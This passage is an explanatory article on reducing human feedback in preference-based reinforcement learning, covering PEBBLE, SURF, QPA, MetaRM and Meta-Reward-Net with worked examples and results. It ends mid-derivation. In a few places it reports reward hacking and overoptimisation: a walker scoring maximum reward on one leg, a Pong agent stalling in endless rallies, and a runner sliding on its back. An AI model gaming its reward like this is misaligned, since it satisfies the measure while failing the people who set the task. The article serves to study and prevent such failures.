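# Reducing human feedback in preference-based reinforcement learning: reusing data, adapting rewards, pretraining across tasks and using transitivity

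## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and why labels are scarce

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as the software that moves a robot, from a person's choices between examples of its behaviour. The person watches two short clips and picks the better one. From many such choices, a neural network learns to score behaviour, and the agent learns by trial and error to behave in ways that score well. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace the approach to two papers that introduced it independently in 2011. The more familiar name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), came later. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably, but Kaufmann and colleagues treat RLHF as the broader one, which also includes learning from corrections, numerical scores and remarks in plain language.

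Rewards are learned from comparisons because good reward functions are hard to write. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a formula that scores the agent's behaviour, and agents often find ways to score highly without doing the task as intended. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reports a simulated two-legged walker that earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. Training on 200 human answers instead produced a walker that used both legs.

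### The reinforcement learning underneath

An agent acts in steps. At each step it receives a *state*, which for a simulated robot is mostly a list of positions and velocities, and chooses an *action*, such as a set of motor commands. The environment then moves to a new state. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing, usually a probability distribution over actions for each state. In the ordinary setting the environment also supplies a reward $r_t$ at every step, and the *return* is the sum of rewards from that step onwards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1:

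$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms use a *Q-function*, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy. With a reasonably accurate Q-function, an algorithm can in principle improve the policy simply by making actions with high Q-values more likely.

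Algorithms differ in what they do with old experience. An on-policy algorithm needs fresh experience for nearly every update. An off-policy algorithm keeps its past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) in a *replay buffer* and goes on learning from random samples of them. The off-policy algorithm that matters most here is soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) set out in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*. It trains two kinds of network side by side. The critic is the Q-function, and its training shrinks the squared gap between its estimate and a target built from the stored reward and the next state:

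$$\Big(Q(s_t,a_t) - \big[r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})\big]\Big)^2, \qquad V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a|s)\big]$$

The actor is the policy $\pi$. Training makes actions with high Q-values more likely, but the $\alpha \log \pi$ term also favours randomness, so the agent keeps exploring instead of settling early on one behaviour. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because overestimated values make the policy worse. Haarnoja and colleagues used SAC to teach a real four-legged robot to walk in about two hours, or 160,000 steps.

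The critic's target includes the stored reward $r_t$. If the reward comes from a fixed formula, the stored value stays valid. If it comes from a network that changes as new preference labels arrive, the rewards in the buffer go out of date, and an off-policy method has to recompute them.

### The training loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the deep-learning version of the method. The review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) credits it as the first paper to represent the learned score with a deep network. The 2017 paper's loop has five steps, and later methods mostly change one or two of them.

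1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program records what happens.
2. The program cuts *segments* out of the recording, short stretches of states and actions, and selects pairs of them. One pair put to a person is a *query*.
3. The person watches both segments as clips and answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". The answer is a *preference label*. The program throws the "can't tell" pairs away.
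4. The program refits the *reward model*, a neural network $\hat r(s,a)$ that scores single state-action pairs, to the labels collected so far.
5. The agent trains on the rewards that the model predicts, and the loop begins again.

Christiano and colleagues ran these processes in parallel, so the agent never had to wait for an answer. PEBBLE collects answers in sessions. On its walking and running tasks with a budget of 1,400 answers, it pauses about every 20,000 steps to collect a batch of 140 answers for the two-legged robots or 70 for the four-legged one.

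Christiano and colleagues found that collecting all the labels at the start, though much more convenient, worked badly. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that the early clips never showed, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable. In the video game Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. Someone therefore has to be available for much of the training, which is one reason labels require more of a person's time than the labeling itself takes.

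### From a choice to a reward

The person compares whole segments, whereas the agent needs a reward at every step. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things from paired comparisons, connects the two. It assumes that the odds of preferring one segment are the exponential of the difference in total reward. For segments $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

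Fitting the reward model then amounts to ordinary classification. The program adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy between these predicted probabilities and the actual answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,y)} \Big( y(1)\log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + y(2)\log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big)$$

Here $y$ is $(1,0)$ if the person chose the first segment, $(0,1)$ if the second, and $(0.5,0.5)$ for a tie.

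Suppose the current model gives the three steps of one segment rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, a total of 1.3, and the three steps of another 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, a total of 0.8. The difference is 0.5, so the odds that the person prefers the first segment are $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, a probability of about 0.622. The loss is $-\ln 0.622 \approx 0.47$ if the person chooses the first segment and $-\ln 0.378 \approx 0.97$ if they choose the second, which also leads to a larger correction to the network.

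That correction applies equally to all three steps of a segment. The label records that the second clip was better, but not which of its steps made it better. The network can learn this only from many labels whose segments share similar states. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a theoretical setting, where the learner gets one bit per episode and no direct information about each step's contribution. The more basic reason labels run short is that each one provides very little evidence about a function with many inputs.

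Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the formula's predictions, because the segments have the same length and both totals change equally. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training on them. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. The basic method has hardly changed since. *PrefO2O* (2026) still sums rewards over a segment, applies Bradley–Terry and minimises cross-entropy.

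### Choosing which pairs to ask about

When answers are scarce, it makes sense not to use them on pairs whose outcome the reward model already predicts well. The usual technique is *disagreement sampling*. The program trains several reward models (an ensemble, commonly three) that differ in their starting weights or in the sample of labels they see. It draws many candidate pairs, computes each model's predicted probability for each pair, and shows the person the pairs where those predictions vary most. Christiano and colleagues drew ten candidates for every pair they showed.

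Suppose three models predict that the first segment in a pair will win with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Whichever segment is preferred, at least one model will be badly wrong. If all three predict 0.5 for another pair, its segments may be about equally good, and disagreement sampling skips it. Entropy sampling, a common alternative, uses a single predictor and picks the pairs with predicted probabilities closest to 0.5, so it may well select this second pair.

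The gains appear on some tasks but not others. Christiano and colleagues found that disagreement sampling did worse than random choice on some tasks. In the PEBBLE experiments, both techniques beat random choice on a four-legged walking task but gave no improvement on two easier ones. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for these methods, confirmed the advantage on the four-legged task, even though the uncertain pairs drew more ties than randomly chosen pairs did. Apparently, a tie between two segments that the model could not rank with confidence is more useful than a clear preference on a pair it already ranked correctly.

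### The usual test bed

Most of the experiments use two collections of simulated tasks. The locomotion tasks come from *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018). Nearly all its rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and evaluation episodes last 1,000 steps, so returns range from 0 to 1,000. The Cheetah is a flat two-legged runner whose reward is its forward speed divided by 10 metres per second, capped at 1. Running at a steady 5 metres per second would score 500. The Walker is rewarded for an upright torso, sufficient height and, in the walking and running tasks, forward speed.

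The manipulation tasks come from Meta-World, which has 50 tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as closing a drawer, opening a door or picking up an object and placing it. The metric is the success rate. Both suites are still in use. *V-Simba* (2026) calls the Control Suite a standard benchmark, and *METTA* (2026) calls Meta-World a popular one.

Success rates on Meta-World, however, are comparable across papers only if the papers used the same version of its reward functions. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, found that at some point the maintainers had replaced the original reward functions with new ones on a very different scale, without documenting the change. On the pick-and-place task, the reward for success fell from around 1,200 per step to 10. One algorithm that trains on ten tasks at once succeeded 26% of the time under the old rewards and 74% under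 the new ones.

The version matters even more in preference experiments, because the labels themselves usually come from that reward. Paying people to answer thousands of queries for every method, task and repetition would be prohibitive, so researchers substitute a *scripted teacher*, a program that reads the hidden true reward and prefers whichever segment has the larger sum:

$$\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2 \iff \sum_t r(s^1_t,a^1_t) > \sum_t r(s^2_t,a^2_t)$$

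The agent has no access to this reward, but researchers can use it to measure how well the agent performs. Lee and colleagues divide the agent's average return by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward, so a score of 1 means the two agents perform equally well. They repeat the measurement at several query budgets.

Experiments that use a script in place of a person are better evidence of how methods compare than of how many answers a real person would have to give. In the robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues, human answers were between half as useful and just as useful as scripted ones on most tasks. People did clearly better than the script only with a four-legged robot called Ant, where they had been told to favour clips in which the robot stood upright, and this instruction turned out to help. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*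 (2023) reports that a competing method performed much worse when scripted labels replaced human ones, and warns against treating the two as interchangeable.

### How many answers, and which efficiency

A method's *feedback budget* is the number of labels it may collect on a task.

| Source | Task | Labels | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | People |
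| Christiano and colleagues | Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | People |
| Christiano and colleagues | Backflip by a one-legged hopper | 900 | People |
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | Control Suite locomotion | 400 to 1,400 | Scripted teacher |
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | Meta-World manipulation | 2,500 to 50,000 | Scripted teacher |
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | Backflip by a one-legged hopper | 50 | People |

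The clips in the 2017 study lasted one to two seconds, and each label took three to five seconds on average. At that pace, 700 labels take at most an hour. The 50,000 labels at the top of the range for manipulation tasks would take 42 to 69 hours to teach one robot arm one skill.

How scarce labels are depends on the task and on who can judge it. Christiano and colleagues estimated that about 5,000 Atari labels cost some $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing, and concluded that further savings on labels were already bringing diminishing returns. That seems right for a single game and untrained raters, but labelling costs more when a robot has dozens of skills to learn or when only a specialist can judge the clips. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) names robotics, healthcare and scientific experiments as areas where expert feedback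 is scarce or expensive, and notes that current methods that learn from a fixed dataset still need substantial numbers of labels.

"Sample efficiency" has two meanings in this literature. In reinforcement learning generally, it refers to environment steps, and Haarnoja and colleagues use it this way when they complain that even fairly simple tasks can take millions of them. It can also refer to human answers. The clearer name for that is *feedback efficiency*, the task performance reached for a given feedback budget. Label-saving methods aim to improve feedback efficiency, since a simulator can run another million steps overnight without anyone answering a question.

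An agent that learns slowly tends to need more labels, because it asks for comparisons throughout training. Lee and colleagues blame the 2017 method's poor feedback efficiency partly on its on-policy algorithms. Environment steps are also harder to collect outside a simulator. *UBP2* (2026) considers them separately from labels because collecting experience may be impractical in high-risk environments.

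Even the number of answers can be a misleading measure of human effort when the types of question differ. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compares preferences with a simpler form of feedback that takes less time per query, so it measures minutes of human time rather than the number of answers. Preferences still performed much better after 20 minutes.

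### Ways to stretch a label

Besides asking better questions, a method can reduce the number of human labels it needs by recomputing the rewards of old experience to keep it useful, and by letting a confident reward model label further pairs. It can also correct the reward model according to how well the agent's Q-function predicts the person's choices. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) cites methods of these kinds as established ways to improve efficiency, and adds one in which a lightweight vision-language model labels the pairs and passes only the uncertain ones to a more expensive judge.

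If there are earlier tasks, a reward model can start from what it learned on them, or the old labels can carry over to the new task. A program can also deduce some preferences without asking. For example, if a person prefers A to B and B to C, then they should prefer A to C.

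## Reusing stored experience and old labels within one task

By the time a person has answered a few hundred queries, a training run has usually stored hundreds of thousands of unlabeled transitions and has a reward model that can score them all. Several methods use both without asking the person any more queries.

### How PEBBLE works

Most of these methods start from PEBBLE, by Lee and colleagues. Newer work that builds on it includes Meta-Reward-Net (2022) and *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), which learns from several experts of differing reliability.

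The first stage of PEBBLE doesn't involve a person. An untrained agent moves at random, so its early clips cover few situations and show no coherent behaviour, and a person has little basis for preferring one to another. PEBBLE therefore spends the first 10,000 steps training the agent on an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

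Here $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s_t$ among the states in the replay buffer. A state scores higher the farther it is from those the agent has already visited, so the agent learns to visit a wide range of states. The first queries can then show a person clips that differ meaningfully.

After that, PEBBLE follows the usual loop of queries, reward fitting and training, but adds a step called *relabelling*. Each time it refits the reward model, it uses the new model to recompute the reward of every transition in the replay buffer. The agent then keeps training on the buffer with SAC until the next session.

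No labels are discarded, so answers from the first session are still used in the last. Relabelling also replaces the novelty rewards from the exploration stage with rewards for the actual task, so that early experience can serve as ordinary training data.

### Why old rewards mislead the agent

Suppose a walking robot can either lunge or take a step from a certain state. An early reward model, fitted to a handful of labels, gives the lunge 0.9 and the step 0.5. Further answers bring the lunge down to 0.1 and leave the step at 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, let both actions lead to states worth 10, with a discount factor of 0.99. The Q-function's training target is the stored reward plus 0.99 times 10:

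| Action | Old reward | Target before relabelling | New reward | Target after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunge | 0.9 | 10.8 | 0.1 | 10.0 |
| Step | 0.5 | 10.4 | 0.5 | 10.4 |

Without relabelling, the Q-function still learns that lunging is better, even though the person has already corrected the mistake. New experience helps only slowly. If half the stored lunges carry the old reward and half the new one, the network's estimate settles near their average of 10.4, which makes the two actions look equally good.

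These errors also build up along a path, because the value of the next state is also estimated from stored rewards. If every reward on a long path is 0.8 too high and the discount factor is 0.99, the overestimate approaches $0.8/(1-0.99) = 80$.

Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem in 2017 by using on-policy algorithms, which need much more experience. Relabelling requires only a pass of a small network over the buffer.

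### What PEBBLE achieved

On three locomotion tasks, Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE with 1,400 labels performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward. They also rebuilt the 2017 method with PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm, but this version fell short of PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels. On six Meta-World tasks, PEBBLE again matched SAC. Opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole took 25,000 to 50,000 labels, while the other four tasks took at most 10,000.

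Lee and colleagues tested each part's contribution by adding the parts one at a time on the four-legged walking task with 1,400 labels. Relabelling brought a large improvement, and adding exploration then sped up learning and improved the final result. Exploration also helped the PPO version on two of the three locomotion tasks. The agent learned more from labels on longer segments than from labels on single steps, probably because longer segments give more context.

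With fewer labels, PEBBLE performs well below an agent trained on the true reward. Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022) compared the two in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. With 500 labels, PEBBLE reached 74% of that agent's performance on Walker walking, 56% on four-legged walking and 86% on Cheetah running. With 50 labels, it reached 21%, 38% and 35%.

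Metcalf and colleagues' method, REED, also uses the unjudged transitions. It trains the reward network on every transition in the buffer to predict an internal representation of the next state from the current state and action, then learns the preferences with a linear layer on top. The network thus learns which actions have similar outcomes before it learns which outcomes people like. With 50 labels, the better of REED's two versions raised performance on Walker walking from 21% to 66% and on four-legged walking from 38% to 83%. The gains were less reliable on manipulation tasks. One version collapsed on both Meta-World tasks, and with 10,000 labels the other was no better than PEBBLE at pressing a button.

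### SURF: labels without a person

Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, went further and let the reward model label pairs that nobody had judged. The program draws pairs at random from the buffer and computes the probability $\hat P$ that the first segment would win. If $\hat P$ is above 0.5, the *pseudo-label* $\hat y$ favours the first segment, and otherwise the second. SURF uses the label only if the model is confident enough:

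$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\text{labelled}} \ell(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,y) \; + \; \lambda \sum_{\text{unlabelled}} \ell(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\hat y)\cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\max(\hat P,\,1-\hat P) > \tau\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual cross-entropy for one pair, and the last factor is 1 if the pair passes the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. Park and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task, and gave pseudo-labels the same weight as human ones ($\lambda = 1$).

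A threshold of 0.99 is less strict than it sounds. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of 0.99 corresponds to a difference in total reward of $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$. Over a 50-step segment, that is an average of about 0.09 per step, which is small for a reward model whose outputs range from −1 to 1. The threshold checks only the size of the predicted gap, so a pair of segments can pass even if the model is wrong about which one is better.

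An accepted pair has a loss below about 0.01, compared with 0.69 for a pair the model can't separate, so one pseudo-label changes the network very little. SURF therefore depends on many of them, and draws ten unlabelled pairs for every human label, or a hundred when the whole budget is under 1,000 labels.

SURF also multiplies the labelled data by *temporal cropping*. It cuts a shorter piece from each of two 60-step segments, starting at a separate random point in each, and keeps the original label. Both pieces have the same length, between 45 and 55 steps, because the formula compares total rewards. With these settings, one answer yields 1,441 different pairs of crops. The pairs overlap so heavily that they add far less information than 1,441 separate answers would, but they teach the network that a small shift in time shouldn't reverse a preference. The original label may be wrong for some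 crops. If a person rejected a clip because the robot fell in its last few steps, some crops will omit the fall but keep the label.

On Window Open, a Meta-World task, SURF reached roughly 100% success with 400 labels, while PEBBLE reached about 50%. SURF beat PEBBLE on all six of Park and colleagues' manipulation tasks and matched SAC on four. On Walker walking with 100 labels, pseudo-labels and cropping each improved on PEBBLE, and combining them did best. The advantage was largest with 50 or 100 labels.

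Park and colleagues also point out that PEBBLE had needed 2,500 labels on Window Open, about six times as many as SURF's 400, but this ratio overstates SURF's advantage. The labels in the PEBBLE paper compared 10-step segments, whereas SURF's compared 60-step ones, so the teacher judged about the same amount of footage in both cases. The direct comparison at 400 labels is better evidence.

### When the reward model reinforces its own mistakes

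Suppose all the labels so far compare slow walking with fast walking. The reward model may learn only that speed is good. Given a new pair in which one robot slides quickly on its back and the other walks slowly, it then predicts with probability 0.995 that the person would prefer the slide. This exceeds the threshold, so the program labels the slide as preferred, and training on that label raises the predicted probability further. Disagreement sampling may not catch the error either. If all the models in the ensemble have learned the same thing, they make similar predictions for this pair, and the program doesn't show it to the person.

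This is known as *confirmation bias*. *Combating Confirmation Bias* (2023) counted the errors in a different problem, matching entries in two databases that refer to the same thing. Wrong pseudo-labels carried over into later rounds of training and accumulated, which severely limited the benefit of pseudo-labelling.

SURF's own experiments show milder signs of this problem. Performance on Walker walking fell when Park and colleagues lowered the confidence threshold to 0.95. It also fell slightly when they raised the number of unlabelled pairs per labelled pair in each batch from four to seven, a drop they attributed to overfitting on unlabelled data. *LEASE* (2024) uses a stricter filter that requires low uncertainty as well as high confidence. This removes more of the bad labels but still lets through errors that the model makes with full confidence.

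Adding more pseudo-labels doesn't solve the problem, because these errors are all biased in the same direction and don't cancel out in a large sample as random errors tend to. For language models, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a bound on the error of a model trained on pseudo-labels. One term in the bound shrinks as the sample grows, but another, for the mismatch between pseudo-labels and true preferences, need not. *ABC-Align* (2026), also about language models, concludes that only evidence from outside the model can remove such a bias. SURF has some outside evidence because every batch includes human labels, but it has the least when the label budget is tiny, which is also when it gains most from pseudo-labels.

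### Labels about behaviour the agent has outgrown

Old preference labels stay true, but they can become less useful as the robot improves. Labels that compare two ways of crawling can improve the reward for crawling, but this does little to improve a robot that can already run. New labels have the same problem if they compare old clips, which can happen in PEBBLE because it draws its queries from stored experience.

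Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this explains why carefully chosen queries often do little better than random ones. They ran PEBBLE with a total of eight labels on a toy task of moving a point across a square to a goal. Both random choice and disagreement sampling mostly picked segments from places that the current policy no longer visited. On three locomotion tasks, they also calculated that the current policy was unlikely to produce the behaviour in PEBBLE's queries.

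Their method, QPA (query-policy alignment), makes three changes to PEBBLE:

- The program draws queries at random from only the most recent trajectories. On most tasks it uses the last 10.
- Half of each training batch for the Q-function comes from those same trajectories and half from the whole buffer, until the labels run out.
- Each label yields 20 cropped pairs.

QPA needs no ensemble, because it doesn't measure disagreement, and the changes take about 20 lines of code.

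Hu and colleagues support the idea with a simple bound. Let $\epsilon$ be the reward model's average error on the states and actions that the current policy visits, and $\alpha$ the average error in estimating the Q-function there. The error in the agent's values, measured against the true reward, is then at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward error in states the agent visits can grow a hundredfold. The bound doesn't include errors elsewhere, but they matter once the policy changes, so the bound is an argument for repeatedly asking for feedback on current behaviour during training.

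The table gives average returns for the locomotion tasks and success rates for the manipulation tasks, over five runs with a scripted teacher.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | SAC on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
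| Door unlock | 2,000 | 74% | 51% | 80% | 100% |
| Drawer open | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |
| Door open | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

QPA had the highest average of the three methods in all 15 combinations of task and budget that Hu and colleagues tested. SURF did worse than PEBBLE in six of them, including all three manipulation tasks, which differs greatly from the results in SURF's own paper. But the results varied widely between runs. On Door unlock, the standard deviation was about 38 percentage points for every method, so a six-point lead there is weak evidence that one method is better.

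An outside test was less favourable to QPA. *SENIOR* (2025), which proposes a competing method, ran PEBBLE and QPA on six manipulation tasks. Both averaged 53% success after a million steps, but they differed widely on individual tasks. QPA reached 80% on one task where PEBBLE reached 42%, and 26% on another where PEBBLE reached 60%. Restricting queries to recent behaviour seems to help reliably on locomotion, but its effect on manipulation depends on the task.

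Performance fell when Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole buffer. Widening the window of recent trajectories from 10 to 50 removed the benefit on four-legged running. Segments from a very small window are also hard to learn from because they come from nearly identical trajectories.

Hu and colleagues also tested QPA with 100 real human labels on Cheetah, and it again learned faster than PEBBLE. Training with the scripted teacher instead produced a more aggressive runner that sometimes rolled over. The script scores only forward speed, so it ranked a robot sliding forward while lying down above one standing still.

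QPA changes which clips the person sees next but keeps the old labels, and there is good evidence for keeping them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained small language models through four rounds of labelling, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, with a much larger reward model in place of human labellers. In each round they fitted a fresh reward model to the latest labels only, to all the labels so far, or to a fixed-size sample from every round. Using all the labels gave by far the best results, though the computing time grew with each round. Some overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score rises without a real improvement, remained after four rounds in every setup they tried.

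### MetaRM: new outputs, old preference pairs

Wolf and colleagues collected new labels in every round. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this in *MetaRM*. They had noticed that as reinforcement learning changes a language model's answers, the reward model gives different answers to the same prompt increasingly similar scores, until the scores no longer distinguish the answers and provide little signal for further training.

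MetaRM retrains the reward model on the original human preference pairs, but uses the new answers to decide which pairs deserve more weight. Each update has four steps:

1. The current language model writes $k$ answers $s_1, \dots, s_k$ to a prompt $x$. Nobody labels them.
2. The program measures how far apart the reward model $r_\theta$ scores them:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j} \text{sigmoid}\big(|r_\theta(x,s_i) - r_\theta(x,s_j)|\big)$$

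3. It moves the reward model's parameters a small step in the direction that increases $J$, which gives temporary parameters $\theta' = \theta + \eta \nabla J(\theta)$.
4. It computes the ordinary preference loss on the old human pairs at $\theta'$, and uses the gradient of that loss to update the original parameters $\theta$.

Using $\theta'$ gives an old pair more influence if learning from it also helps to separate the new answers, and less if learning from it would push the new scores closer together.

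Dou and colleagues tested this on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and had human judges compare the trained model's responses with those from before reinforcement learning. On harmlessness, MetaRM's win rate rose from 48% in round one to 72% in round three, then fell to 68%. On helpfulness, it rose from 44% to 69%, then fell to 65%. On summarisation, it peaked at 77% in round four and fell to 69% in round five. Each comparison used only 100 prompts, so any one of these declines could be due to chance, but all three tasks show a decline, as do GPT-4's ratings. Old pairs apparently remain useful for three or four rounds before new labels become necessary.

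The method has a weakness similar to SURF's. $J$ rises when the scores move apart, whether or not the better answer gets the higher score. In the 2025 conference version, *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, Dou and colleagues report that the reward model stayed as accurate as an ordinary one on held-out preference pairs. But those pairs come from the original dataset, so they don't test how well the model scores the new answers. The human win rates are better evidence that it mostly gave the better new answer the higher score.

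### Reusing the labels or reusing the reward model

In all these methods, the reward model keeps changing along with the agent it trains. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that training a new agent from scratch with the finished reward model often fails, even when the original agent performs well.

Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, with 2,000 synthetic labels. They trained an agent and a reward model together, froze the reward model, and trained new agents on it from random starting points. They also varied the original agent's training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of labels fixed. Training the original agent for longer improved its performance but made the new agents perform worse.

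McKinney and colleagues suspect that the cause is which clips received labels. An agent that trains longer between sessions spends more of the run performing well, so most of its labels compare two clips of good behaviour. The reward model then learns very little about bad behaviour, or about how to get from bad to good. The original agent no longer needs that information, but a new agent does because it starts out behaving badly.

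A smaller experiment shows another way to fail. In a 20-by-20 grid, a wall with a narrow gap separated an inside room from an outside one, and the agent earned reward for staying inside. The original agents rarely went outside, so few labels covered the outside room. There the reward network sometimes gave high scores that no label supported, and a new agent could pursue them. With a single reward network, nearly as many new agents did much worse than the original as did much better. With the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original, because errors in unlabelled regions partly cancelled out.

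McKinney and colleagues didn't find the same decline with longer training in an even simpler grid. They left out PEBBLE's exploration stage, which might have produced labels on more varied behaviour. The risk is probably greater with QPA, because it deliberately fits the reward model to the agent's current behaviour.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeated the retraining test for a method that corrects an existing reward function instead of learning one from scratch. New agents trained on the corrected rewards came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose simulation, though, performance got worse when the new agent trained for many more steps than the reward correction had used. The paper recommends training a new agent for about as long as the original.

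Keeping the labelled segments is safer than keeping only the finished reward model, because the program can then collect a few labels on the new agent's clumsy first attempts and fit a reward model to the old and new labels together. Refitting a network to the old labels alone wouldn't fill the gaps, because those labels don't cover the bad behaviour.

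## Correcting the reward by how well the Q-function predicts preferences

In PEBBLE and SURF, the reward model learns from the labels, and the agent's Q-function learns from the reward model. If the resulting Q-function predicts the person's choices wrongly, that error isn't used to correct the reward model. *Meta-Reward-Net* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) adds this correction. It checks how well the Q-function predicts the labels, then adjusts the reward model so that a Q-function trained on its rewards would predict the labels better.

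The idea comes from Meta Pseudo Labels, an image classification method. A teacher network labels images for a student network, and the teacher changes according to how well the student then classifies images with human labels. In Meta-Reward-Net, the reward model is the teacher and the Q-function is the student. SURF has no step that checks whether training on a pseudo-label improves predictions of human labels.

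### One optimisation inside another

*Bilevel optimisation* means choosing one set of values when the quality of the choice depends on the solution to a second optimisation problem:

$$\min_\psi F\big(\psi, \theta^*(\psi)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\psi) = \arg\min_\theta G(\psi,\theta)$$

The lower-level problem finds the best $\theta$ for a given $\psi$. The upper-level problem looks for the $\psi$ whose resulting $\theta$ does best on $F$. Similarly, pupils learn what they can from the exercises a teacher sets, and the teacher judges the exercises by the pupils' exam results.

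Here $\psi$ are the parameters of the reward model, $\theta$ are those of the Q-function, $G$ is the usual critic loss, and $F$ is a preference loss computed from Q-values. Solving the lower-level problem properly would require training a Q-function to convergence after every small change to the rewards, so Liu and colleagues replace it with a single gradient step.

### One cycle of Meta-Reward-Net

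1. The program draws a batch of transitions from the replay buffer and scores them with the current reward model. It copies the Q-function and takes one training step on the copy. This is the *trial update*.
2. It tests the copy on the labelled pairs. For each segment, it looks up the Q-value of the first state-action pair, written $x^1$ for one segment and $x^2$ for the other, and turns the two values into a probability:

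$$P_Q[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp Q(x^1)}{\exp Q(x^1) + \exp Q(x^2)}$$

   The cross-entropy between these probabilities and the person's answers is the outer loss, $\mathcal{L}_Q$.

3. It works out how $\mathcal{L}_Q$ depends on the reward model through the trial update, and moves the reward model a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. It discards the copy, scores the same batch again with the corrected reward model, and uses the new rewards for an ordinary SAC update of the real Q-function and the policy.

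The reward model also keeps training on the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which compares total rewards over whole segments. Liu and colleagues argue that the method needs both losses, because the ordinary loss keeps the rewards consistent with the person's choices and the outer loss makes them better for training a Q-function. Most of the rest of the method, including the exploration stage and relabelling, comes from PEBBLE. The method averages the rewards from three networks and selects queries by disagreement sampling.

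SAC updates the Q-function and the policy at every training step, but the outer loss corrects the reward model only once every 1,000 to 10,000 steps, depending on the task. This amounts to about 100 to 1,000 corrections over a million steps.

### Which transitions gain reward

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the state-action pairs in the batch, $s'_i$ the state that followed $x_i$, and $\eta$ the learning rate. The trial update is

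$$\hat\theta = \theta - \frac{2\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[Q_\theta(x_i) - r_\psi(x_i) - \gamma V(s'_i)\big]\,\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(x_i)$$

The reward model enters only through $r_\psi(x_i)$, because the program holds $V$ fixed. If $r_\psi(x_i)$ rises slightly, $\hat\theta$ moves by $2\eta/n$ times that amount along $\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(x_i)$, the direction that raises the Q-value of $x_i$. The chain rule then gives the gradient for the reward model:

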